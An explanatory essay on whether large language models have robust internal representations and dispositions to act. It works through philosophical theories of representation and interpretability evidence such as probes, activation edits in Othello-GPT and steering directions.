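# Do large language models have robust internal representations and dispositions to act?

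## What is being asked about language models, representation and action?

A large language model is a neural network whose basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with numbers that come from training on examples. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. People readily describe these assistants the way they describe each other, saying that an assistant believes the meeting is on Tuesday, wants to fix the bug or intends to run the tests next. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions "folk psychology", and they disagree about whether such explanations are literally true of any language model.

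In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein (2026) split the dispute into two questions, whether language models have robust internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They give three reasons why the answers matter. First, if models have beliefs and desires, we can use these to explain what a model does, much as we explain what a colleague does; otherwise such talk is at best an elaborate metaphor. Second, whether models have desires bears on their moral status because, on one important account, a being can suffer harm when its desires go unsatisfied. Third, much of the worry about the safety of advanced AI assumes systems with goals of their own and a view of how to reach them.

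### From a prompt to a prediction

Goldstein and Levinstein use the example prompt "The cat sat on the". The program first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the five words can count as one token. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the full dimensions of a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 61 layers and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

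The program looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. In the largest K2-Horizon model the list has 6,144 entries. At this point the list for "cat" is the same in every text, so it carries no information about the "The" in front of it.

The layers add the context. In each one, a mechanism known as attention works out how relevant the other available positions are to a given position and mixes in information from them. In simplified form, the update adds to the list at position *i* the sum

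*a*(*i*,1)·*v*(1) + *a*(*i*,2)·*v*(2) + … + *a*(*i*,*i*)·*v*(*i*)

where *v*(*j*) is information drawn from position *j*, and the *a*'s are positive numbers that add up to one. If the *a* for "cat" is large when the layer updates "sat", the new list for "sat" can carry the information that the subject was a cat. A small network inside the layer then reworks the list at each position separately, and the results go on to the next layer.

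The sum stops at position *i*, so the state at a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The list for "cat" therefore contains no information about the cat having sat. Any information that affects the next word has to reach the last position, the final "the", because the model computes its prediction from the list there.

After the last layer, the model turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. "Mat" gets a sizeable share and "aardvark" very little. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write this as P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it. A separate procedure picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly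 random, so the same model can produce different texts from the same prompt, which makes it harder to test whether its behaviour is consistent. The interactive tool *Transformer Explainer* shows these steps in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine how the model looks up embeddings, how it distributes attention and how each layer changes its lists of numbers. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while making a particular prediction, so they vary with the prompt. For the five-token prompt, the lists that the 61 layers output contain 61 × 5 × 6,144 activations, or about 1.9 million.

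Goldstein and Levinstein's hypothesis about representation concerns activations, but they also give weights a role. They draw on an older distinction between what a person believes all the time and what the person is thinking of at the moment. Someone asleep, for example, still believes that Lima is the capital of Peru. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's weights would store standing representations like this one, and its activations would be the representations in use.

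Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model the start of an existing text and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. They then adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable, using a method called gradient descent. Given "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model should learn to favour "way". The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token, so the error is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 0.11 if it was nine tenths. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner note, does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

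Further training turns a language model into a chat model, which answers as a conversational assistant. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the essential idea as having people or other AI systems rate responses, then training the model to give the kind that rates well. Developers now use a longer sequence of stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on another open model, lists them in order: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

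The K2 Team trained K2-Horizon's largest model in an intermediate stage on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including records of agents at work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version acted in a setting such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a checking program scored the result. The team merged the five versions into one model and finally trained it on demonstrations. So a current agent has been trained a good deal on whether its actions succeed, as well as on predicting the next word.

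Later training can also change the relation between what a model represents and what it answers. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes, which are small separate classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Probes distinguished German texts written by people from those written by AI well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made these answers less sensitive to the difference on average. Probes also classified statements with and without "not" as true or false with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. Post-training therefore had opposite effects on the answers in the two tasks, and in some models the representation itself changed too. Both tasks show that a wrong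 answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant information internally, which is one practical reason for studying internal states and behaviour separately.

### Why belief and desire need both parts

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model's activations represent the world, meaning that they refer to things and have truth conditions. A state refers if it is about some object or property. It has a truth condition if it would be accurate in some possible situations and inaccurate in others. For example, a dot drawn north of a river on a map refers to a town, and is accurate only if the town lies north of the river. For the prompt, the question is whether some pattern in those 1.9 million numbers is about a cat, and would be wrong if the dog had sat instead. Goldstein and Levinstein test this against five conditions from existing theories, which concern the information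 a state carries, its effects, its role in reasoning, its structure and its origin in a process of selection.

Their other question is whether a model's behaviour is stable enough to be best explained by goals. A chat model acts by producing text, while an agent can also edit files or browse the web. They remark that questions about representation apply mainly to language models, and questions about action mainly to the chatbots built on them.

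A representation alone does not amount to a belief. Suppose two people both represent that it is about to rain. One wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella, while the other has a wilting garden and leaves the watering can in the shed. To predict what either will do, we need to know both what they want and what they think the weather will be. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone who desires a thing tends to do what would probably achieve it if their beliefs were correct. Someone who believes a thing tends to do what would probably fulfil their desires if that belief and their others were correct.

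Interpretationist philosophers hold that behaving in the right way is enough to have beliefs and desires. Representationalists also require internal representations, but they agree that a belief must play the right part in producing behaviour. A barometer, for example, carries information about a coming storm but has no beliefs about it, because it isn't trying to do anything.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't rely on theories like these. They argue directly from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein instead check whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories. They mention but set aside the possibility that models are so unlike earlier minds that there is no fact about whether existing concepts of the mind apply to them.

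### What Goldstein and Levinstein conclude

They reach three conclusions:

- Language models do have robust internal representations.
- Whether they have robust action dispositions is an open question.
- The existing sceptical challenges to representation fail.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss three objections to the claim that language models have internal representations: models learn only from text, developers train them only to predict words, and memorised text and shallow shortcuts explain their behaviour. A separate challenge is instability, the tendency of a model's behaviour to shift with small changes to the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the most serious threat to folk psychology in these systems, and they offer two possible replies without claiming that either succeeds. They say that most of their discussion is about representation, so their uncertainty about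 action rests on a much shorter examination than their confidence about representation does.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) stated the same three conclusions in their preprint as in the revised version, which they published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* on 13 July 2026. The revision adds a discussion of agents that write software and run long tasks, along with the remarks about models and chatbots and about the balance of the paper. It also drops the preprint's claim that language models will have a folk psychology if they have both internal representations and action dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein now treat both as necessary but do not say they are sufficient. This caution seems right, since a system might have representations and stable tendencies that have little to do with each other.

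### What "robust" means

Goldstein and Levinstein never define "robust" formally. They come closest when they propose studying how models' strategies in games vary with the prompt, to find out whether the models' plans are "robust to a range of perturbations". The word has to mean something slightly different for each of their questions.

A representation is robust if the same internal state stands for the same thing, and plays the same role in the model's computation, across changes of wording, context and task that leave that thing unchanged. For example, if a pattern of activations robustly represents that the cat is on the mat, it should occur with "The cat sat on the mat", "On the mat sat the cat" and a French translation, and it should affect the answer to a quiz question as well as the next line of a story. A pattern that occurred only with the first sentence might be tracking a string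 of words. A robust representation can also be false, since a model could stably represent the cat as being on the mat when it is in the garden.

An action disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. It is robust if the system keeps pursuing the same end when details irrelevant to that end change, and adapts its means when circumstances require it. It does not require identical output. A chess player who is robustly disposed to win makes different moves in different positions, but deliberately losing a won game because the opponent's last message contained a typo would be evidence against that disposition. An agent with a robust disposition to repair a program tries another fix when its first one fails, and does so whether the instructions came as a paragraph or a list.

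Under both definitions, robustness is a matter of degree and depends on a judgement about which changes ought to make no difference. A model should clearly give the same date for the Battle of Hastings whether the question is curt or polite, though perhaps not in the same tone. A request to play a character who gets dates wrong is harder to judge, because the false answers could come from a failure of the model's disposition to answer correctly or from a stable disposition to do what the user asks.

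### Questions that are easily confused with these

Whether a model's text means anything is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare a person who knows no French and recites French sentences by sound. We can wonder whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them without doubting that the person has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from, as a photocopy does, but they then raise a difficulty for this idea. If text can inherit meaning this way, a model's meaningful output does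 not prove that the model has a mind.

Intelligence, in the sense of doing well at hard tasks, is a separate matter. Leading models match or exceed people on many tests of science, mathematics and programming, but Millière and Buckner warn that further evidence can overturn an inference from good performance to competence. They cite the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. Language models are not such tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, but the example still shows why how a system arrives at its answers matters to whether it has beliefs.

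A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They also cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein examine theories that explain representation by physical processes. On these theories, a system could represent the world without experiencing anything. Some philosophers reject these theories and hold that representation depends on conscious experience. On their view, experiments on a model's activations alone would not show that it represents anything.

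## What makes an internal state a representation?

A theory of representation has to explain both why a state represents anything at all and why it represents, for example, a cat rather than a dog. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) distinguishes these as questions of status and of content. The explanation can't take meaning for granted. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) points out that saying a thought is about measles because it means measles does not explain why it is about measles.

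Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five of their conditions, which philosophers originally proposed to deal with different problems.

### The five conditions

The first condition for representation is that a system's internal states carry information about the world. In 1977 Dennis Stampe raised a case against the old idea that a picture or a thought represents whatever it resembles. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Fred Dretske developed a related idea in 1981, based on the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is one. Others have required only that the state raise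 the probability.

A system can contain information that has no effect on what it does. A tree's rings carry information about its age, for example, but its growth doesn't depend on the number of rings. Jerry Fodor's 1975 account excludes such cases by requiring representations to have causal power, meaning they help to produce behaviour. Laubrock's tests found that language models also contain information that doesn't affect what they do, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the claim that a model forms a representation as separate from the claim that the model uses it.

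Fodor also required representations to interact in the ways that folk psychology would lead us to expect. In a person, for example, the thought that it is raining combines with the thought that rain cancels the match to produce the thought that the match is off. A machine state that occurs whenever it rains and makes the machine print the word "Tuesday" carries information and has causal power, but it does not work like a thought about rain. Goldstein and Levinstein look for such interactions in world models, which are connected sets of representations of how a domain is arranged and works.

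In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie held that mental states represent the world by mirroring its structure, as a map does. Distances on a map mirror distances on the ground, so a driver can use it to work out how far away the next petrol station is, whereas a warning light can indicate only that fuel is low. But shared structure alone can't determine what a state represents. Four dots in a square match four towns and four table legs equally well, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that shared structure may leave open which of the matching things a state refers to. Millière and Buckner add that such matches are trivially easy to find, so a match matters only if the system's success depends on it.

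The remaining condition concerns a state's history. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tie content to function, and function to what natural selection favoured. Toads, for example, have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states were better at catching flies, so on Neander's view the states represent small, dark, moving objects. These theories can explain error because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state that has the function of responding to one thing can be triggered by another. For a language model, training would have to take the place of natural selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does.

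### Why information alone leaves no room for error

Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks that it is a cat. If a mental state represents whatever causes it, then the content of Joan's state is "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Every other apparent mistake would disappear in the same way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Similarly, under Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that there is a cat only if there is a cat, so no state can carry false information.

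Mutual information is a weaker notion that allows for imperfect correlation. It measures how much we learn about one variable by finding out the value of another:

*I*(*X*,*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

The entropy of *X*, *H*(*X*), is the average uncertainty about *X* before we learn *Y*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Entropy in bits is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value.

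Take 100 prompts, half about a cat and half about a dog, and one activation that is either high or low. It is high for 45 of the cat prompts and 5 of the dog prompts. Before we look at the activation, each animal has a probability of one half, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. A high value makes "cat" 90% likely, and a low value makes "dog" 90% likely. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

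so the activation carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the animal. A perfect match would give 1 bit. An activation that was high for half the cat prompts and half the dog prompts would give 0.

The calculation gives no reason to count the five dog prompts with high values as errors. Those five prompts and the 45 cat prompts with high values together form an odd category. The activation carries a full bit about membership in this category, because it is high for every member and low for everything else. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, this activation would represent the odd category and would never be wrong. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the animal in the prompt carries 0.53 bits about the activation, though nobody would say that the cat represents the activation. Landau and Keren (2026) conclude in *The Concept of Representation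 in ML* that correlation can't explain why a state has one content rather than another.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to pick out the causes that fix a state's content. Stampe proposed that a state represents what causes it under normal conditions. People rarely mistake foxes for cats in good light, so Joan's state would not represent foxes. But a cat in good light also casts a pattern on the retina, and this proposal doesn't explain why the state represents the cat rather than the pattern. In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carries information about by the end of a learning period. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the state during that period if one had appeared, so we could just as well say that the pupil had learned to detect cats or foxes, not just cats.

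Fodor proposed that the wrong causes of a thought depend on the right one. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra only because zebras do, whereas zebras would have this effect even if painted mules did not. Critics reply that an electrode in the brain might produce the same thought even if zebras did not. Appealing to function may not single out the right cause either. If rabbits that freeze when they see dogs survive better, natural selection will favour neurons that fire at dogs, but also neurons that fire at anything that looks like a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories reports that no solution has won general agreement.

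If content depends on selection, it also depends on the past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. The copy would behave like the original, but on the classical version of the theory its states would represent nothing, because natural selection never shaped them. Landau and Keren recommend Nicholas Shea's response, which is that the copy's states would have no settled content at first but would acquire it as the copy learned from success and failure. On this version, a history of learning can give a system's states content, as evolution did for the toad's, so a system that never evolved can still have representations.

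### Two accounts for neural networks

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for neural networks that tighten these ideas. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

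To test whether activations carry information about a property, an experimenter trains a probe to predict the property from the activations and checks that it predicts well on new inputs. The probe's expected error, in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known, so a low error sets a minimum on the mutual information between the activations and the property. If the property has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's error is 0.47 bits, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about it.

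Experimenters test whether a model uses information about a property by intervening, which means editing the model's activations. They make the property harder for probes to read, change as little other information as possible, and check whether the output gets worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of use, even if it made the answer worse, because both verbs are singular.

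An experimenter can test for misrepresentation by changing the activation to indicate the correct value and checking whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Perhaps it represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. A model whose activations carried no information about parts of speech might make the same error, but it would not be misrepresenting the word's part of speech, because it would not represent parts of speech at all.

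Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions and illustrates them with a map of Toronto:

- Information: the state carries information about some feature, so their mutual information is above zero.
- Exploitability: the system can use the state in a way that depends on this information. A traveller can navigate with the map, but someone who could only soak up spilled milk with it could not exploit what it shows.
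- Robust behaviour: exploiting the information enables behaviour that concerns the feature and that holds up under small changes in conditions.
- Mechanistic role: the state is one of the causes at work in producing that behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but it doesn't guide any behaviour to do with ink, so it doesn't represent the ink.

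Yetman holds that these conditions together are enough for representation but leaves open whether each is necessary. Harding presents the three criteria more modestly, as building blocks for a theory.

The accounts also differ in scope. For Harding, a pattern represents a property relative to a particular task. Yetman objects that having a map should help to explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman's version is closer to what robustness requires. A pattern that tracked whether a subject was singular in one task, and did nothing elsewhere, could meet Harding's criteria for that task without being a robust representation.

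### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Yetman deliberately leaves out the misrepresentation criterion. Harding and Shea want representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman replies that neither explains anything unless we also consider the procedure that uses the representation. Someone who reads an accurate map with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a representational state, yet nobody can know something false.

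The map examples show that accuracy is distinct from success, but none of them is a representation that cannot err. The highway map misrepresents the side streets, and Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. The argument from knowledge isn't decisive either, because someone who knows that the shop is open has a belief that would have been false if the shop had closed early. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that we need misrepresentation to explain how agents learn from mistakes and why certain actions fail. Goldstein and Levinstein's own hypothesis, that activations have truth conditions, also implies that an activation can be inaccurate.

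So the criterion should stay for their purposes. But it needs a standard of correctness, which Harding gets by stipulating the task. In the example of the 100 prompts, an experimenter who chose the task of detecting cats would count ten errors, while one who chose the odd category would count none. Millière and Buckner observe that probes and interventions can't show by themselves that a state can be correct or incorrect. A theory of what the state is for has to supply the standard. Of the five conditions, selection supplies that standard most directly, so the case for truth conditions depends on it more than on any of the others.

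### Are the conditions too easy to meet?

Machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activations a representation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes. Ramsey (2015), in *Must Cognition Be Representational?*, objects to such loose notions. If every causal step between input and output counts, saying that a mind represents the world means only that something inside it affects what it does, which Ramsey calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". According to *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011), Ramsey had already argued in a 2007 book that only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind are true to the idea of representation, and that other uses of the word come closer to describing a receptor or a causal go-between.

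The information condition is especially easy to meet in a large network. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and properties grows as models get bigger. Yetman's other conditions are meant to rule out correlations that the system doesn't use. They exclude the ink, but a thermostat seems to meet them. The bend of its metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, and the strip works the switch that keeps the room warm through ordinary changes in the weather. Perhaps a thermostat does represent temperature in a thin sense, but then finding that sort of representation in a language model would tell us little about whether the model has beliefs.

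Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may satisfy some of their conditions to some degree, but they argue that language models satisfy them to a higher degree, so the case for representation in language models is significantly stronger. The comparison is plausible, especially for reasoning, since a language model can use the same fact in a translation, a summary and an answer to a question. But it doesn't establish how fully a system must satisfy the conditions to have representations. For Harding, that threshold depends on what we are trying to explain. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's grammar, but it gives little guidance on what a mind would require.

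The standard would be much more demanding if a single state had to meet all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein don't show that any state does. They support different conditions with results from different systems, including Othello-GPT, a small model of a board game, and GPT-3, a general language model. These results could all hold even if no single state met all five conditions. A state's effects also have to match the information it carries. Suppose an activation carried information about cats but affected the output only by making the style less formal. It would have both information and causal power, but its effects would give us no reason to say that it represented cats.

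Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we should allow for several vehicles and formats of representation inside one network. A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. If this is right, the state that a probe finds might differ from the state that mirrors the structure of a domain, even in the same model, and there is a real risk of mistaking one for the other.

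Several theories of representation have more than one condition. Fodor required both causal power and sensible reasoning, Neander combined causes with functions, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that structure has to be combined with other conditions. To satisfy a theory of this kind, one state has to meet at least two conditions, with the same content for both. Goldstein and Levinstein could answer that the conditions come from rival theories, so a follower of Dretske doesn't have to care whether a state also mirrors the structure of the world. But showing each camp that its own condition holds would be enough only if each theory had a single condition.

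### Is there always a fact of the matter?

In the toad, a single neural state meets all the main conditions. It carries information about prey, helps make the toad snap, and exists because it helped earlier toads feed. Our concepts of mind developed around people and animals, so they may not settle whether a system has representations when it meets some conditions but meets others only partly or not at all.

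This is one reason to take seriously the possibility, which Goldstein and Levinstein set aside, that the question has no determinate answer for language models. They also suggest that the models may reveal flaws in existing theories of representation. In either case, it might be better to ask how to redesign our concepts of the mind, a project philosophers call conceptual engineering, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that their findings could matter to it too. Whether a particular activation affects a particular answer is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether we call the activation a representation.

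Content can be indeterminate even when it is clear that a state represents something. Harding allows that if no intervention can separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them a pattern of activations represents. Similarly, philosophers can disagree about whether the toad's state is about flies, food or small dark moving things without concluding that the toad represents nothing. If an experiment does not distinguish between "cat" and "small furry pet" as the content of an activation, the activation may still be a representation.

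## Do activations carry information that the model uses?

Goldstein and Levinstein's first two conditions are that a state carries information about the world and that it helps produce behaviour. Experiments can test both fairly directly. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

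### A model trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times since the players put them down.

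Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as F5 D6 C3, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. The model has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. Its weights began as random numbers, so at first it had no information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, one version's top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time in games outside its training data, compared with about 7% for an untrained network. A version trained on a smaller collection of championship games reached about 95%.

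Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all. To test memorisation more directly, Li and colleagues removed all games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained the model again. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the model's top prediction was still legal 99.98% of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some test positions may have appeared in training, but only as different lists of moves.

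They then trained probes on the activations to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A probe with a 1.7% error rate shows that the activations carry a lot of information about the board, but the model still might not represent the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might record only which moves the players made, while the probe learns the rules of Othello during its training and uses them to work out the board. Or the model might contain information about the board but not use it.

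One way to check whether the probe is computing the board itself is to train it on the activations of an untrained network, which still preserve some information about the moves. A probe that could work out the board from any trace of the moves should do well there too. On the untrained version of Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the probe did most of the computation, though training might also have made the moves easier to extract from the activations.

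To find out whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change it. In a simplified example adapted from Goldstein and Levinstein, a probe relies on one activation that is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. We give the model a list of moves that leaves the square black, then change the activation from 1 to −1. If the model uses this activation to keep track of the square, it should now predict the moves that would be legal if the square were white. If its predictions stay the same, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use, at least in this task.

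The real information in Othello-GPT is spread over many activations, so Li and colleagues used the probe to find the edit. They changed the activations **x** in small steps,

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*/∂**x**

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, the method that trains a network, except that it adjusts the activations and leaves the weights alone. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly undo it.

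They tested 1,000 positions, editing the model's activations to change one square in each. If the new board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted every illegal move on the list and every legal move missing from it. Measured against the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong prediction counts twice, once for the illegal move and once for the legal move it displaced, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

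In another 1,000 tests, the edited boards were ones that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have learned from any legal game which moves they allow. The average number of errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The natural explanation is that the model computes legal moves from something that works like a board, and that the edit changed a square on it.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear because the linear probes had failed. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they are trained to classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This change raised accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

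A linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour because the colour depends on the product of two variables, and the probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opposing disc. The disc is black if *t* × *m* is 1 and white if it is −1. The probe can therefore read *m* but not the colour, even if the activations contain both *t* and *m*. An accuracy of 75% is roughly what we would expect from a probe that identified the empty squares, about half of the total, and guessed the colours of the discs.

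The discovery also made editing easier. To turn an opposing disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues simply added the "mine" direction to the activations:

**x**′ = **x** + α**d**

A direction here is a fixed list of numbers, **d**, as long as the list of activations. Adding a direction to the activations left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the model's board and left an average of 0.02 errors.

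Nanda and colleagues found support for the distinction between mine and yours inside the model as well. Some of its attention mechanisms draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's. The distinction makes sense in a game with the same rules for both sides, but the original experimenters chose the categories people see on the board, black and white. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

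When a probe fails, the experimenter may have looked for the wrong property, so the failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. Even if a probe succeeds, the model may be using a different property closely related to the labeled one. The nonlinear probes identified black and white correctly, and edits based on them worked, but "mine" and "yours" better describe what the model computes with.

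Othello-GPT doesn't always depend on its internal board either. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, perhaps because rules of thumb are enough when few squares are empty. But the board still mattered in the second half of the game, where their edits to it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to have more than one way of making its predictions, at least one of which uses the board.

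Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello moves, and the board features they learned were very similar, so the result isn't specific to one small network.

### Probes and edits in language models

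Othello is an unusually easy case because an experimenter can calculate the true state of all 64 squares after every move and knows exactly which predictions should change after an edit. Nobody can list everything a conversation might be about in the same way. The same basic test can still be applied to language, as in Harding's example of removing the information that a subject is singular. Goldstein and Levinstein report that experiments of this kind have found states that track grammatical number, subjects and factual associations.

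Probes on language models need better controls than probes on Othello-GPT, because a language model's activations are rich enough for a probe to pick up accidental differences between the examples. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for the abstract concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wrote their examples in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In a pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while in the sentence without the concept, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something.

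Two controls can check that a probe isn't learning the concept by itself. One is to scramble either the text or the labels during training and then test the probe on the original examples. If the probe still did well, its accuracy couldn't depend on a real connection between the activations and the concept. The other is to make the probe so small that it has little capacity to learn anything complicated. In Llama-3-8B, where an ordinary linear probe has 4,096 weights, probes with fewer than 80 still achieved good accuracy. This is good evidence that the concepts are easy to read from the activations. But neither control changes the model's activations, so they can't show whether ambition, as the probe detects it, affects what the model writes.

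Researchers can steer a model by pushing its activations in the direction that a probe reads. This can be a poor test of whether the model uses that information, because the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose activation *a* is the sum of a signal about whether a review is positive and some unrelated noise, while activation *b* contains only the same noise. The best probe computes *a* − *b*, which cancels the noise. To make the model treat the review as more positive, however, we need to raise only *a*. Pushing in the probe's direction would also lower *b*, which is unrelated to the review's tone.

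Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three open models, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. Between the kind of direction that separates examples most cleanly and the simple difference between the two groups' average activations, they tried a range of intermediate directions. A stronger push will usually have a bigger effect on everything, so they compared directions at the same side effect, measured as the average over neutral sentences of

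∑ *p*₀ ln(*p*₀/*p*₁)

where the sum runs over possible next tokens, *p*₀ is a token's probability without the push and *p*₁ is its probability with it. The result is zero if the push leaves the model's predictions on those sentences unchanged.

In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering direction was closer to the simple difference than the best probe's direction was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction changed the models' preferences between answers only 21–64% as much as the simple difference did, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

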